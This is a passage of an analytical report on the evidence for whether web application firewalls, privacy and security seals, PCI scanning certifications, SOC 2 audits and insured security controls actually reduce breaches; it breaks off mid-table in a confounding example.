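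Eight of the 20 consumer products use another company's detection engine. Three use Bitdefender's, three use Avira's, and AVG and Norton use Avast's. If Avast, AVG and Norton all sell well, a buyer has much less than three independent reasons to trust the engine they share.

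## Web application firewalls: adoption under a payment-card rule

A web application firewall (WAF) filters traffic between the public internet and a website's own software, such as a shop's catalogue and checkout. Businesses adopt WAFs largely to comply with the payment-card industry's security standard, which requires one, or something equivalent, on public websites that handle card payments.

An ordinary network firewall filters messages mostly by their source and connection type, so it has to admit nearly everyone who visits a public website. A web application firewall also inspects the contents of each request. If a customer types "red boots" into a shoe shop's search box, the firewall finds nothing suspicious and passes the request on. Another visitor might type a database command into the same box, hoping that the shop's software is badly written and will run the command and return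 stored card numbers. The firewall detects the command, blocks the request and sends back an error page.

The second visitor's attack is an SQL injection, named after a common database language. Investigations of stolen card data had often traced the theft to such attacks, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008). The Council, founded by Visa, MasterCard and three other card companies, writes the payment-card standard.

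A firewall can block input that matches a list of forbidden patterns, or allow only input that matches a list of permitted ones. The second approach can stop new kinds of attack. OWASP CRS's *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance* describes a free, widely used set of firewall rules whose strictest level allows little beyond letters, digits and basic punctuation. That level blocked attacks on Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program, before the project had written a rule for it. These strict rules also commonly cause false alarms.

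### Why owners loosen a firewall or only log

Firewalls can block harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a post on a programming forum that asks for help with a database command. The Council warned in its 2008 guidance that firewalls may also block large uploads or text in foreign languages until the owner adjusts the filters. At a shop that receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, a firewall with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would block 100 of them, and some of those would be purchases.

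Blocked purchases are more likely to bring complaints than missed attacks, so owners have a stronger everyday reason to loosen the rules than to tighten them. OWASP CRS recommends narrow exceptions with documented reasons, and warns that owners can easily go too far by switching off whole groups of rules.

An owner can also set the firewall to log suspicious requests or raise alerts without blocking anything. The owner then loses no sales to false alarms, but every attack reaches the website. Someone who investigates an alert quickly may still limit the damage, but an attack that copies a customer database could be over before anyone opens the alert.

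### What the payment-card rule requires

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. In 2008, its Requirement 6.6 let the owner of a public website choose between a security review of the site and a firewall in front of it. The PCI Security Standards Council thought using both would be ideal but accepted that this might cost too much. It also judged that a proper review could protect a site at least as well as a firewall, provided the owner fixed any flaws it found before the site went live.

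The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, version 4.0.1 (2024), kept this choice as Requirement 6.4.1 until 31 March 2025. Firms that chose the review had to have application-security specialists examine the site at least once a year and after significant changes. They also had to correct every vulnerability and then re-evaluate the site.

Requirement 6.4.2 then removed the choice by requiring "an automated technical solution". This is usually a firewall, though the standard also describes software that runs inside the website's own program and blocks abnormal behaviour. Version 4.0.1 was still current in June 2026, when the Council invited comments on it, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

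To check compliance with 6.4.2, an assessor examines the tool's settings and logs and interviews the staff responsible for it. The assessor has to confirm that the tool:

- sits in front of the public website, with settings meant to detect and prevent attacks
- is running and up to date
- generates audit logs
- either blocks attacks or raises alerts that staff investigate immediately.

The requirement sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate, and the assessor doesn't have to send any test attacks through the firewall. A firewall that stops 30% of attacks and one that stops 95% can both pass. The old review option came closer to testing results, because the firm had to fix the flaws and then check the site again. Other parts of the standard still require secure coding and vulnerability scans, but these address flaws in the website and don't measure how well the firewall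 works.

The Council has never treated buying a firewall as enough. It warned in its 2008 guidance that a firewall does not ensure compliance unless the owner also positions, configures and monitors it properly. The standard also includes an objective of real-time protection against malicious attacks, but only firms that design their own controls have to show that they meet it. Firms that take the ordinary route just have to meet the listed requirements.

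If every online shop under the standard has to run a web application firewall, a shop's use of one is no evidence that the firewall works. Shops still choose between products, so a product's market share could be some evidence of how well it works. However, a shop that only wants to pass its assessment has good reason to pick a cheap firewall that rarely blocks customers, and market share would then mostly reflect price and false-alarm rates.

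### What firewall owners reported in 2019

In April 2019, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, completed a survey of 595 people responsible for firewalls at organisations in the United States. Help Net Security's *Organizations dissatisfied with WAFs ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost* reported that 66% of the organisations considered the firewall critically important, while 43% used it only to generate alerts. Ponemon's *The State of Web Application Firewalls* reported that only 40% of respondents rated their satisfaction 7 or higher on a scale of 1 to 10. The organisations spent an average of about $420,000 a year on firewall products and another $200,000 on staff to manage them.

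Many organisations therefore kept paying for a tool that the people managing it did not rate highly. Forrester's *The Web Application Firewall Market Is Ripe For Disruption* describes a similar pattern among ten vendors that the analyst firm evaluated for early 2020. Forrester called the firewalls ubiquitous and "table stakes", yet was struck by the negative feedback from customers whom the vendors had put forward as references. Vendors presumably choose their happiest customers as references, which makes the complaints stronger evidence of dissatisfaction.

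Published accounts of the survey differ on how often attacks got past the firewall. In Ponemon's summary, 65% of respondents said this had happened frequently (23%) or sometimes (42%) in the previous 12 months. Help Net Security gave the figure as 86%. Franklyn Jones, the marketing chief of the survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, gave 65% in a company post and 86% in *Most Organizations Are Dissatisfied with Their Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* (Jones, 2019). The higher figure may include people who answered "rarely", but this is a guess.

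The share of organisations that used the firewall to block attacks is also unclear, and could be anywhere from 22% to 57%. Data Center Knowledge's *Web Application Firewalls Aren't Doing the Job, Survey Finds* reported that 43% used it for alerts, 35% for "detection and blocking", and 22% for "both functions". Because these add up to 100%, the 35% may have used it only for blocking, which would mean 57% blocked attacks. But Ponemon's summary put the share of firewalls that both detect and block at 22%, under a heading stating that most were used only for detection.

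The survey recorded opinions, and Ponemon did not test the firewalls, so the 65% figure isn't a detection rate even if it is right. The owner of a firewall that stopped 9,990 of 10,000 attacks could fairly answer "sometimes", because ten got through. Another owner might answer "never" because nobody had noticed the attacks that succeeded.

Cequence had an interest in the results because it sold a competing way to protect websites. Jones's post concluded that web application firewalls "waste time and money and barely do their job well", and announced that Cequence would launch a new product on 3 June. This is a good reason to discount the headline about dissatisfaction. There is less reason to discount the answers about alerts, because they describe a setting that respondents could check.

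The payment-card standard accepts an alert-only firewall if staff investigate alerts immediately. Organisations in the survey had an average of 2.5 full-time employees to manage the firewall. A team that size works about 100 hours a week in total, so it could not cover all 168 hours without help from colleagues.

### Expert estimates and laboratory tests

Holm and Ekstedt (2013), in *Estimates on the effectiveness of web application firewalls against targeted attacks*, asked 49 experts how often a firewall would stop injection attacks by a professional tester who had spent a week preparing. The experts considered every combination of four conditions: whether the person tuning the firewall was experienced, whether that person put a lot of effort into it, whether they used an automated testing tool, and whether an experienced operator monitored the firewall while it ran. The researchers pooled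 the answers with a standard method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

The median estimate was 80% with all four conditions and 25% with none. These estimates are also opinions, but they were gathered more carefully than answers to a satisfaction survey, and they concern attackers who are hard to stop. The experts thought tuning mattered a great deal and having an operator helped only slightly. Under Requirement 6.4.2, an assessor checks that a firewall is running and that it either blocks attacks or raises alerts that someone investigates, but does not have to judge how well it is tuned. Two shops could therefore pass the same assessment with very different levels of protection.

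SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP v3.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* (2024) measured the security of 12 cloud firewalls by running more than 3,500 attacks against them. Overall security scores ranged from 64.8% for Airlock to 98.8% for Imperva, which also produced the 2012 antivirus report. Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft scored between 80% and 88%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their firewalls to customers who already rent their servers, so convenience alone could explain many purchases of these firewalls.

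The scores cover more than attack detection, including whether the firewall itself has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Five of the 12 products fell short of a perfect score on that part. The report's statistical table places Airlock ahead of Amazon on recall, the reverse of their overall order. Recall normally means the share of attacks caught, but it doesn't here, because the table counts harmless requests that a firewall allowed as "true positives".

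False alarms were rare. SecureIQLab simulated more than 6,500 ordinary shopper actions, and the worst product allowed 99.9% of them. So a firewall can score high on security and raise few false alarms on a shop it suits. A real website with unusual forms, foreign-language text or years of old code could be much harder to protect.

SecureIQLab had attempted to test 15 products, but the report has no scores for three of them, from Akamai, Fastly and Radware, only a note to contact the laboratory. Akamai later commissioned the *2025 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Comparative Vendor Report* (2025) from the same laboratory for a comparison of its firewall with those of Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare. When vendors can influence which results appear, the published scores probably make the market as a whole look better than it is.

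SecureIQLab announced that it would fund its 2026 comparison itself and that vendors would not influence the results. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) lists 12 vendors and a publication date of 3 August. Thales, which owns Imperva, advertises a result of 100% security efficacy and no false positives in its *SecureIQLab 2026 Cloud WAAP CyberRisk Validation Report* (2026). The caution about perfect antivirus scores also applies to this result.

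Firewalls scored much lower in a study that used different attacks. BetaNews' *Over half of public vulnerabilities bypass web application firewalls* reports that the security vendor Miggo tested leading firewalls against a sample of more than 360 publicly known flaws, and attacks on 52% of the flaws got through. Miggo promotes firewall rules that AI tailors to each flaw, and it found that these could stop over 91% of the attacks that got through, so it has an interest in both numbers. Its result is still compatible with SecureIQLab's, because a firewall may recognise most attacks of a familiar type, such as a database command in a search box, but miss attacks that exploit an oddity in one program.

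### React2Shell and the paid search for gaps

In December 2025, one such flaw, React2Shell, was an unusually public test for firewall makers. It affected React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites, and let an attacker run commands on a website's server without logging in. Vercel maintains a website framework that depends on this toolkit and hosts customers' sites behind its own firewall.

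The React team published the flaw and a patch four days after a developer reported it, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Cloudflare (2025) turned on blocking rules on 2 December, before the announcement, and applied them by default even to customers on its free plan. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) describes similar advance protection for all its users, and dates the first public tools for exploiting the flaw to 4 December.

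The early rules had gaps. On 5 December, Vercel offered outside researchers $25,000 or $50,000, depending on severity, for each demonstrated way past its protections. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part, and that the company paid out over $1 million and updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists additional rules against attacks that could get past the first ones.

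The bounty avoided part of the problem that Grigg saw in hiring a burglar to test an alarm, because Vercel paid only for demonstrated gaps and did not have to judge whether the researchers were competent or honest. Vercel had helped design the original rules with the React team and had given them to every customer, but neither that knowledge nor the number of users had revealed these gaps. Wide use did make the repairs more valuable, since each update protected every site on the platform at once.

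Vercel also reported that its firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts against vulnerable sites over the following weeks, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period. That number doesn't show how well the firewall worked unless we also know how many attempts got through. Many attempts also come from automated programs that try the same attack on site after site. CyberScoop reported that sensors run by the security company GreyNoise had recorded 8.1 million attempts.

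Vercel could count the attacks its firewall missed because it had also added a protection on the servers, which stopped attacks that got past the firewall. If the firewall blocked 6 million attempts and the server protection caught another 6,000, the firewall's detection rate would be 99.9%, but it would be about 91% if the server protection caught 600,000. Vercel concluded from its data that the firewall had been "extraordinarily effective".

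This is better evidence than the 6 million alone, because it comes from real attacks and a method that could have shown the firewall failing. But it is still a company's judgement of its own product, and counting attempts gives great weight to crude attacks that automated programs repeat. Vercel was more cautious in its bulletin to customers, which warned that firewall rules could never guarantee complete coverage and that only an upgrade would fully fix the flaw. On 6 December, the company urged customers whose sites had been online and unpatched two days earlier to replace their passwords and other secrets.

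### What an imperfect firewall is worth

Firewalls can prevent a lot of harm even if they are only a "bandaid", which is how Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, acknowledged people widely regard them. Suppose 1,000 shops have the same unpatched flaw. Automated programs attack all of them with a newly public method, and skilled attackers target 20 of them with their own methods. Without a firewall, all 1,000 shops suffer a break-in. A firewall that recognises only the public method would fail to protect those 20 shops, but it would still prevent 98% of the break-ins.

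A firewall is especially useful in the days after a flaw becomes public and before a firm patches it. The payment-card standard gives firms up to a month to install critical patches, but tools for exploiting the React2Shell flaw were public within about a day. A firm that needs two weeks to test a patch on a large website would be in serious danger without temporary protection. By mid-December, attackers had exploited React2Shell at more than 60 organisations, according to a Palo Alto Networks investigation cited by CyberScoop.

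This benefit depends on the firewall maker reacting quickly. For React2Shell, the rules arrived before the announcement, but that flaw was famous and the companies had coordinated in advance. Miggo found that leading vendors took 41 days on average to publish a rule for a specific flaw. By then, a firm that installs patches within the month the standard allows would already have fixed the flaw, although the firewall's general rules may already have stopped some attacks.

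For some flaws, no safe rule exists. In May 2026, the React team and Vercel disclosed several more flaws in React and Next.js. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company's existing rules already covered some of them, and Cloudflare soon added a rule for another. It did not apply rules for several others to all customers, because those rules could break legitimate websites. Vercel judged that a firewall could not reliably block attacks on the new flaws and added no rules, so its customers had to install the patches to be safe.

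## Trust seals and compliance certificates: whether certified companies are safer

A certificate lets a customer rely on someone else's inspection. An online shop may display a seal from a company that reviewed its privacy practices, and a supplier of software, including AI products, may send customers an auditor's report on its security. How much either should reassure customers depends on what the inspector checked and which companies asked for an inspection.

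Compliance theatre means meeting the form of a requirement without providing the protection it is meant to ensure. For example, a company may write a plan for handling break-ins because an auditor asks for one, then file it without showing it to the staff who would have to follow it. Similarly, a shop may satisfy the payment-card rule with a firewall that stops few attacks.

A certificate is evidence of safety only if safe companies are more likely to hold it than unsafe ones. Edelman (2009) derived this condition from Bayes' rule in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. It is equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 1, and the ratio depends on how readily the certifier passes each kind of company and how often each kind applies. If a certifier passes 95% of safe applicants and 90% of unsafe ones, and both kinds are equally likely to apply, the ratio is 1.06. If unsafe companies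 are twice as likely to apply, the ratio falls to 0.53, and a certified company is more likely to be unsafe than an uncertified one.

Customers rarely see these rates, but they can ask whether the certifier tested a company's protections or only read descriptions of them, and what happens to applicants that fall short. A certifier that refuses few applicants may still be strict, since it may make them fix their faults before passing them. A certifier that rarely requires fixes or withdraws certificates is more worrying.

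### Why untrustworthy sites may apply first

A seal is worth most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. Suppose a privacy seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous bookshop would gain only $3,000 from it, because customers already trust the shop. A little-known honest shop would gain $6,000. A third shop, which sells its customers' email addresses to spammers, would gain $10,000, because the seal reassures visitors who had good reason to worry.

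If the certifier checks nothing, the famous shop doesn't apply and the other two buy the seal. Half of the sealed shops are then dishonest, compared with a third of all the shops. This is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates for a certificate are the most eager to get one. If the certifier instead requires applicants to stop selling addresses, which earns the dishonest shop $8,000 a year, that shop would lose $3,000 by applying, so only the little-known honest shop buys the seal.

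Edelman suggested two reasons why companies may keep paying for a seal that anyone can buy, even though visitors should eventually learn to ignore it. Some visitors learn slowly, so the good reputation of the seal's early members protects later, worse ones. Others may never learn, and the seal stays profitable if there are enough of them.

The way certifiers are paid makes strict checks less likely. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers get paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant. Anderson had seen the same problem when vendors paid for evaluations of their own secure computers. A certifier with a reputation for strictness might earn more in the long run, but only if customers can tell that it is strict.

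### TRUSTe and a stricter rival

TRUSTe ran the best-known privacy seal of the 2000s, which Microsoft and eBay displayed. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own accounts of their practices. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

To find out how sealed sites behaved, Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with the company SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems visited websites, typed a different email address into each sign-up form, and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and checked for spyware.

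Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Most sites with the seal were trustworthy, but the seal was slight evidence against a site's trustworthiness. Its likelihood ratio was about 0.45, so a visitor who saw it should have lowered the probability that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

Large commercial sites might be more likely to buy a seal and also more likely to fail an automated test, because they have more forms and downloads that could fail it. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The association between having a seal and failing the test became weaker but remained statistically significant.

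He also found that TRUSTe's membership had worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. This fits the idea that bad sites exploit a reputation that good ones built, although Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor rated them. (The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% above, presumably because the full list includes sites too obscure for the main comparison.)

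TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme and that a database error had put a third on its customer list. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

The dispute is partly about what a privacy seal should cover. One of the four sites, Maxmoolah, sent 485 emails a week to an address a tester gave it. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit the number of emails, so a site could send that many and still qualify for the seal. A visitor who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct would have misjudged both the rules and the site.

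A rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an organisation that handles complaints about businesses, and have a satisfactory complaints record. Of its 287 sites, 3 (1%) were untrustworthy. If they had been untrustworthy at the same rate as uncertified sites, the expected number would have been about 7. At that rate, 3 or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence that stricter checks help. The evidence for complex sites is less clear. Edelman wrote that the advantage held there too, but in his table the seal's coefficient is negative and not statistically significant.

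BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates for its stricter seal, Privacy. It had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones. Its Reliability seal, which involved lighter checks, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the Privacy members. Ranking the two seals by the number of sites that displayed them would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

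### The missed annual checks

TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit organisation. According to the FTC (2015), the final order banned further misrepresentations and required TRUSTe to pay $200,000.

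TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the company regretted not living up to its own standards.

The case concerns whether TRUSTe did the checks, and it doesn't show how many of the unchecked sites had broken the rules. But missed checks are a plain example of compliance theatre, because a visitor sees the same seal whether or not anyone checked the site that year. The Commission was also slow to act. It endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation, and took action against TRUSTe 15 years later.

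### Security seals and a deliberately flawed shop

Other seals are meant to show that a site is protected against attackers. The seal company scans the site daily or weekly for weaknesses and, in some cases, for malware. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) examined ten such companies and found 8,302 websites that used their seals. The antivirus brands Norton and McAfee accounted for more than 80% of the seals, which the researchers attributed to brand recognition. The Norton seal stayed visible even when a scan had found weaknesses, so visitors could not tell from the seal whether the site had passed its latest scan.

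The researchers built an online shop with 12 known flaws and bought seals, or obtained free trials, from eight of the companies. The best scanner found 5 of the 11 flaws it claimed to cover, and two scanners found none. Those two mostly looked for open network ports and particular files, so they were unlikely to find flaws in the shop's own software. Three general-purpose scanners found 5 or 6 of the same 11 flaws. This suggests that the seal companies could have done somewhat better, but that any automated scan would have missed many of the flaws.

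Van Goethem and colleagues offered a commercial reason for the weak scans. A professional tester can work through a long list of false alarms, but a shop owner who loses a seal over one will complain or leave. Seal companies may therefore tune their scanners to raise fewer alarms.

To test real sites, the team asked 1,000 seal users for permission to attack their sites. Nine agreed. The researchers allowed one working day per site and found severe flaws in seven. Three of the four shops among them let the researchers order goods at whatever price they chose. The sample was tiny, at about 0.1% of the sealed sites, and the owners who agreed may differ from those who didn't. The test also included no unsealed sites, so it can't show whether sealed sites are more or less secure than others.

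For that comparison, the researchers matched 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed ones of the same type and similar popularity. They then looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice that they could observe without attacking anyone. Three differed significantly:

| Protective measure | Sites with seals | Sites without seals |
|---|---|---|
| Stops scripts from reading login cookies | 42.3% | 30.0% |
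| Stops other sites from submitting forms in a user's name | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| Stops other sites from displaying the page inside their own | 3.7% | 5.1% |

The researchers concluded that sealed sites were no more careful than the rest. That is a fair summary of a mixed result, but the largest difference favours the sealed sites, on a measure that earlier research had linked to fewer break-ins of some kinds. The table supports neither the claim that sealed sites are much safer nor the claim that they are more dangerous, as TRUSTe's members were.

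### Scanners that the payment-card industry approves

An industry body could exclude poor scanners by testing them before letting them issue certificates. The PCI Security Standards Council does this for firms that scan online shops. Merchants need a passing scan every quarter. Most small merchants have no on-site audit and rely instead on these scans and on questionnaires they fill in themselves.

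Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. The Council's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six firms, four of which the Council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the firm demanded and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

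| Scanner | Price | Approved by the Council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Repairs demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

All six scanners passed the shop while it still had serious flaws. None detected that it sent customers' login details without encryption or found the SQL injection flaws in its two login pages. Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results because they ran on the same system, although one cost six times as much as the other.

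Weak detection explains only some of the failures. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required a repair. The other four reported the problem and issued the certificate anyway. Rahaman and colleagues suggested that a lenient scanner might earn more, because merchants who keep failing will switch to another. Scanner 2, the strictest, also wrongly flagged a harmless currency menu as an SQL injection flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite the menu to pass.

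The team then ran 17 low-impact tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They did not confirm that these sites had certificates. They assumed that most did because banks require them, but some banks may not check.

The most common of these flaws, found on 63% of sites, was loading code from another company's server without checking that nobody had altered it. This is a risk, but an attacker must first tamper with the other company's code. More serious flaws were rarer: 14% of sites could send sensitive information without encryption, and 5% exposed their database to the internet. The 86% figure is therefore good evidence that the industry doesn't enforce its own rules, but weaker evidence that most sites that take card payments are easy to steal from.

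Critics of the standard often cite certified companies that were breached, such as the retailer Target, which lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. These cases show that a certificate doesn't guarantee security. But as with infections among antivirus users, they can't show that certificates are useless, because nearly every merchant has to hold one.

When Rahaman and colleagues sent the Council their results, it passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests. The Council said that it kept changing those tests to stop scanning firms from gaming them, and that it routinely warned or removed firms after customers complained.

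### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a dispute began over whether some companies had received security reports without a real audit. It concerned Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software, which gathers evidence of a company's security measures and prepares it for an auditor. Its customers mostly wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on how a company protects its customers' data, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

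The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that a former client writing as DeepDelver had accused Delve of generating fake compliance reports and using "US-based auditors" that were fronts for foreign certification mills. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a further allegation, that these auditors approved the reports without scrutiny, and warns that the companies that relied on them may be liable.

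Delve denied the allegations. It said that it neither conducts audits nor issues fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor, TechInformed reported. It attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's later response, which called the criticism a mix of fabrication, selective screenshots and data taken out of context, and said the evidence pointed to a malicious attack rather than a genuine whistleblower. Delve also offered every customer a free re-audit. Accorp, an audit firm named in the allegations, denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

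Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors use templates too. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* also lists an allegation that templates can't explain, which is that conclusions were written before the auditor had seen any evidence. The auditors' working papers could settle whether this happened, since they should show what each auditor tested and when. No regulator had opened a formal case by 4 April 2026, according to Analytics Drift, so the central claims were still allegations then.

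Auditors had complained about cheap, fast reports before the Delve dispute. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that any five such reports would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheaper auditors, so it has an interest in making this criticism. According to the same article, many companies want a SOC 2 report because a contract requires one. Such a company may be happy with a quick, superficial audit, at least until a customer rejects the report.

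Delve's popularity served as a selling point. Insight Partners advertised Delve's more than 500 customers in *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* when it invested. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that when clients asked hard questions, the founders offered names such as the AI companies Lovable and Bland, and "every Fortune 500", as proof. If customers were buying speed, those names could be evidence that Delve delivered reports quickly, but not that anyone had carried out the audits. The AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x later announced they were moving to rival platforms.

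Another AI client, LiteLLM, makes software that connects applications to many different language models. It had hired Delve to obtain two certifications, according to DigitalToday. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM's software containing malware that stole passwords and other credentials. The company left Delve soon afterwards. Dholakia's post announcing the change, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, said that LiteLLM would recertify through Delve's rival Vanta and was looking for independent auditors to verify its security.

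It is doubtful that a proper audit would have caught the weakness that LiteLLM's bad certificate missed. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that LiteLLM had completed its recertification. Then, on 21 October, the company's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) disclosed. The new report may well have rested on a much better audit. But a SOC 2 report gives an opinion on a company's controls over a past period, and even a careful auditor can't promise that attackers won't find a way around them.

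### Certificates as a minimum standard

A certificate could be useful even if it doesn't show which certified company is safest. Security certification might force the worst companies to fix their worst faults, much as a driving test keeps some people off the road until they learn basic skills. Edelman cites economic theory in which a certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

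The best support for the idea that certified companies are safer comes from the study by Rahaman and colleagues. The researchers had to fix three flaws in their shop to pass even the weakest scanner, and 21 to pass the strictest. A merchant who started with an equally flawed shop would have ended up with a safer one, whichever scanner they chose.

No scanner passed the shop until the researchers had removed three flaws: a database with its default password, file directories that anyone could browse, and an outdated web-server feature called TRACE. The team found neither of the first two on any of the 1,203 real websites it measured, and found the third on 4%. But 14% had unencrypted sensitive information, a flaw that every scanner missed.

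Scans that set a minimum standard would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Modern software may ship without those flaws. Two outdated kinds of encryption were absent from the real sites, even though some scanners would have let them through. The team's gentle tests may also have missed some browsable directories. Scans of the same shops before and after their first certification would be much better evidence, but none of the three studies included them.

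Even if the minimum is real, it is low, and companies differ widely above it. Rahaman and colleagues found that none of the 288 sites in their most popular group exposed its database to the internet, compared with 27 of the 105 in their least popular group. If all these merchants had passed their quarterly scans, as the researchers assumed, a passing scan could not have helped a customer tell the two groups apart.

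## Security controls measured in use: insurance claims and a randomised trial

A company that buys cyber insurance tells the insurer which protections it uses and later reports any break-in it wants the insurer to pay for. Anyone who holds both records can check whether firms with a given protection had fewer incidents. Like vendors that sell warranties, insurers lose money when a protection they trusted fails.

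The industry calls such protections controls. A control can be a product, such as a firewall, or a routine, such as installing security updates within a week.

### Matching questionnaires to claims

The insurance broker Marsh asks its clients hundreds of questions about their controls. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan, published in 2023, matched the answers to American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that clients reported but that caused no insured loss. About 9.6% of firms had an incident that year.

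For each control, the analysts divided the incident rate of firms without it by the incident rate of firms with it, and called the result its signal strength. If 10% of firms without a control had an incident and 5% of firms with it did, the signal strength would be 2. These ten controls had the strongest signals:

| Control | Firms that had it | Signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
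| Software that limits administrator rights on employees' computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on individual computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| A security team or contractor that monitors alerts | 88% | 2.19 |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Network intrusion detection | 88% | 1.67 |
| Patching critical flaws within seven days | 53% | 1.57 |
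| Opening email attachments in isolation before delivery | 75% | 1.56 |
| A monitoring team with round-the-clock cover and other extras | 85% | 1.56 |

Among these ten controls, popularity predicted signal strength poorly. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. However, ten controls are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

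Hardening ranks first in both columns, but its score depends on the few firms that lacked it, 40 in every 1,000. If the overall incident rate applies to those 1,000 firms, about 18 of the 40 had an incident, compared with 78 of the other 960. A firm that could not enforce settings on its own computers in 2021 probably had other problems. Marsh McLennan published neither the number of firms nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell how much of the 5.58 is due to chance.

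Fast patching is less strongly associated with avoiding incidents than hardening is, but wider adoption might prevent more harm because so few firms do it now. If these associations were entirely causal, 46 of the 96 incidents per 1,000 firms would be prevented if every firm patched high-severity flaws within a week, compared with 15 if every firm adopted hardening.

The two patching results suggest that the association isn't entirely causal. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet patching them quickly had the weaker association. Perhaps only unusually diligent firms patch the less serious flaws within a week, and their diligence protects them in other ways.

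Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires proof of identity beyond a password, did surprisingly badly given that insurers had made it one of their main demands. Its signal strength was 1.25 when firms required it for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators' accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. The signal rose to 1.44 for firms that required it in all three places, and Marsh McLennan concluded that MFA works well only if it is in place everywhere. This is plausible, but such firms are probably also more careful in general.

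### How a useless tool could score 1.5

Careful firms tend to buy more tools and also have fewer incidents for other reasons. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both adoption and outcomes. Suppose that half of 1,000 firms are careful, with a 5% incident rate, and half are careless, with a 15% rate. A tool that does nothing is bought by 80% of the careful firms and 40% of the careless ones:

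| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the tool | 400 | 200 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 8.3% |
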